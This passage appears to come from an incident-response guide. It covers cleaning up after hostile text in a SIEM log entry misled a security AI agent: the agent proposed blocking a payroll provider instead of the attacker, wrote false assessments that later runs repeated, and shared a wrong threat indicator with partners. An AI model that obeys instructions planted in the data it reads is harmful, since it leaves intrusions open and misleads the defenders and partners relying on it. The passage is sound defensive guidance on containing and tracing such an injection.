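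The team then stops every run of the agent, including those on other alerts, because those runs may have read the same log entry. Pausing a run is better than killing it if the software allows, since killing it can destroy the contents of its memory. New alerts go straight to people. A team that can't handle them all without the agent should decide in advance which ones it will look at first.

Next, an administrator revokes the agent's credentials in the SIEM, the report store and the outside services. In this case the hostile text misled the model and the attacker probably stole nothing, but replacing the credentials takes little effort. If the agent's machine shows signs of malware, the team should copy the disk and rebuild the machine before issuing new credentials.

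The team has to preserve the evidence before anyone starts cleaning up. It suspends automatic deletion and copies the traces with their full text, the agent's memory, the report store, the original SIEM entries, and the exact versions of the model, prompt and connectors. These copies need the same access restrictions as the originals. The team also checks the traces' hash chain against the copies held elsewhere.

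### Finding everything the text affected

The investigator already knows which web request contained the hostile sentence, and searches the traces for that entry to find the runs that read it directly. The investigator then lists what those runs saved or sent, looks for later runs that read any of it, and repeats the search until no new runs turn up.

| Run | What it read | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
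| R-0214 | The hostile log entry | The payroll block, an assessment and the shared indicator |
| R-0347 | The same entry, while investigating another alert | A closed alert about a web server |
| R-0552 | The assessment from R-0214 | A second assessment, repeating the false claim |
| R-0731 | The second assessment | A proposal to block another of the provider's addresses |

A search for the log entry alone would have found only half of these runs, because the later two never received the attacker's sentence. An analyst reading their traces would see only the team's own reports.

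A run may have read the entry without being misled by it, so a person has to review each output. The review should begin with the closed alerts, because nobody else is likely to look at those again. The team should reopen the alert about the web server and keep it open until that review is complete. The team also has to ask its analysts where else they used the assessments, since traces won't show a paragraph pasted into an email.

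### Cleaning the store and reversing actions

The team removes both assessments from the report store, the search index and any notes in the agent's memory. It keeps their identifiers on a list of withdrawn documents so that a nightly import or restored backup can't bring them back. The log entry stays in the SIEM as evidence, but the agent's account should no longer be able to retrieve it. The team can then use a test copy of the agent to search for the suspicious domain and check whether anything remains.

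The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that a team can return to one that behaved properly. This would help after a bad prompt edit or connector update. In this case the agent had not changed, and an older version would have read the same false assessments. Restoring the whole report store to its state at 02:14 would remove them, but it would also delete every genuine report saved since then, a loss that may be acceptable after six hours but not after six weeks.

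The firewall rules carry run numbers, so the team can find and review every block that came from the affected runs. The team also has to return to the original alert. The agent proposed blocking the payroll provider's address instead of 203.0.113.45, so the laptop may have stayed in contact with its controller for more than six hours. An analyst should disconnect the laptop at once and investigate the intrusion from the beginning, without relying on the agent's account.

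### Retracting shared intelligence

To withdraw the indicator in STIX, the team publishes a new version with the same identifier, a later modification time and the "revoked" field set to true. Revocation is permanent, so a corrected indicator needs a new identifier. The team should also revoke any other record that links the payroll address to the malware, because a partner's system may store that link separately from the indicator.

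Revoking the indicator doesn't remove a block from a partner's firewall. Some partners may have copied the address into their own records without the original identifier, and others may use software that ignores revocations, so the team has to contact a person at each recipient. The message should give the indicator's identifier and the time it was shared, explain that the address belongs to a payroll provider, and ask the recipient to remove any blocks and warn anyone they passed it to. It should describe the hostile sentence without quoting it, since a recipient's agent may read the message first.

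If the shared record also contained restricted details from the partner bank's report, the team has to tell the bank, because a retraction can correct a false claim but recipients will already have read those details.

Before putting the agent back into service, the team adds a harmless version of the 01:52 web request to its test set, along with the rule that holds any proposed block on an address that isn't in the alert. It then reruns the whole set. The agencies advise reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures, so this agent could start with lookups and be allowed to propose blocks again later.

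The team should rehearse all of this before a real incident, using a test indicator and a partner who has agreed to take part. It can plant one false report, let copies of the agent build ten outputs on it, and time how long the people on duty take to stop the agent and find all ten outputs. If they find only seven, the team can use the other three to identify which links the traces fail to record.
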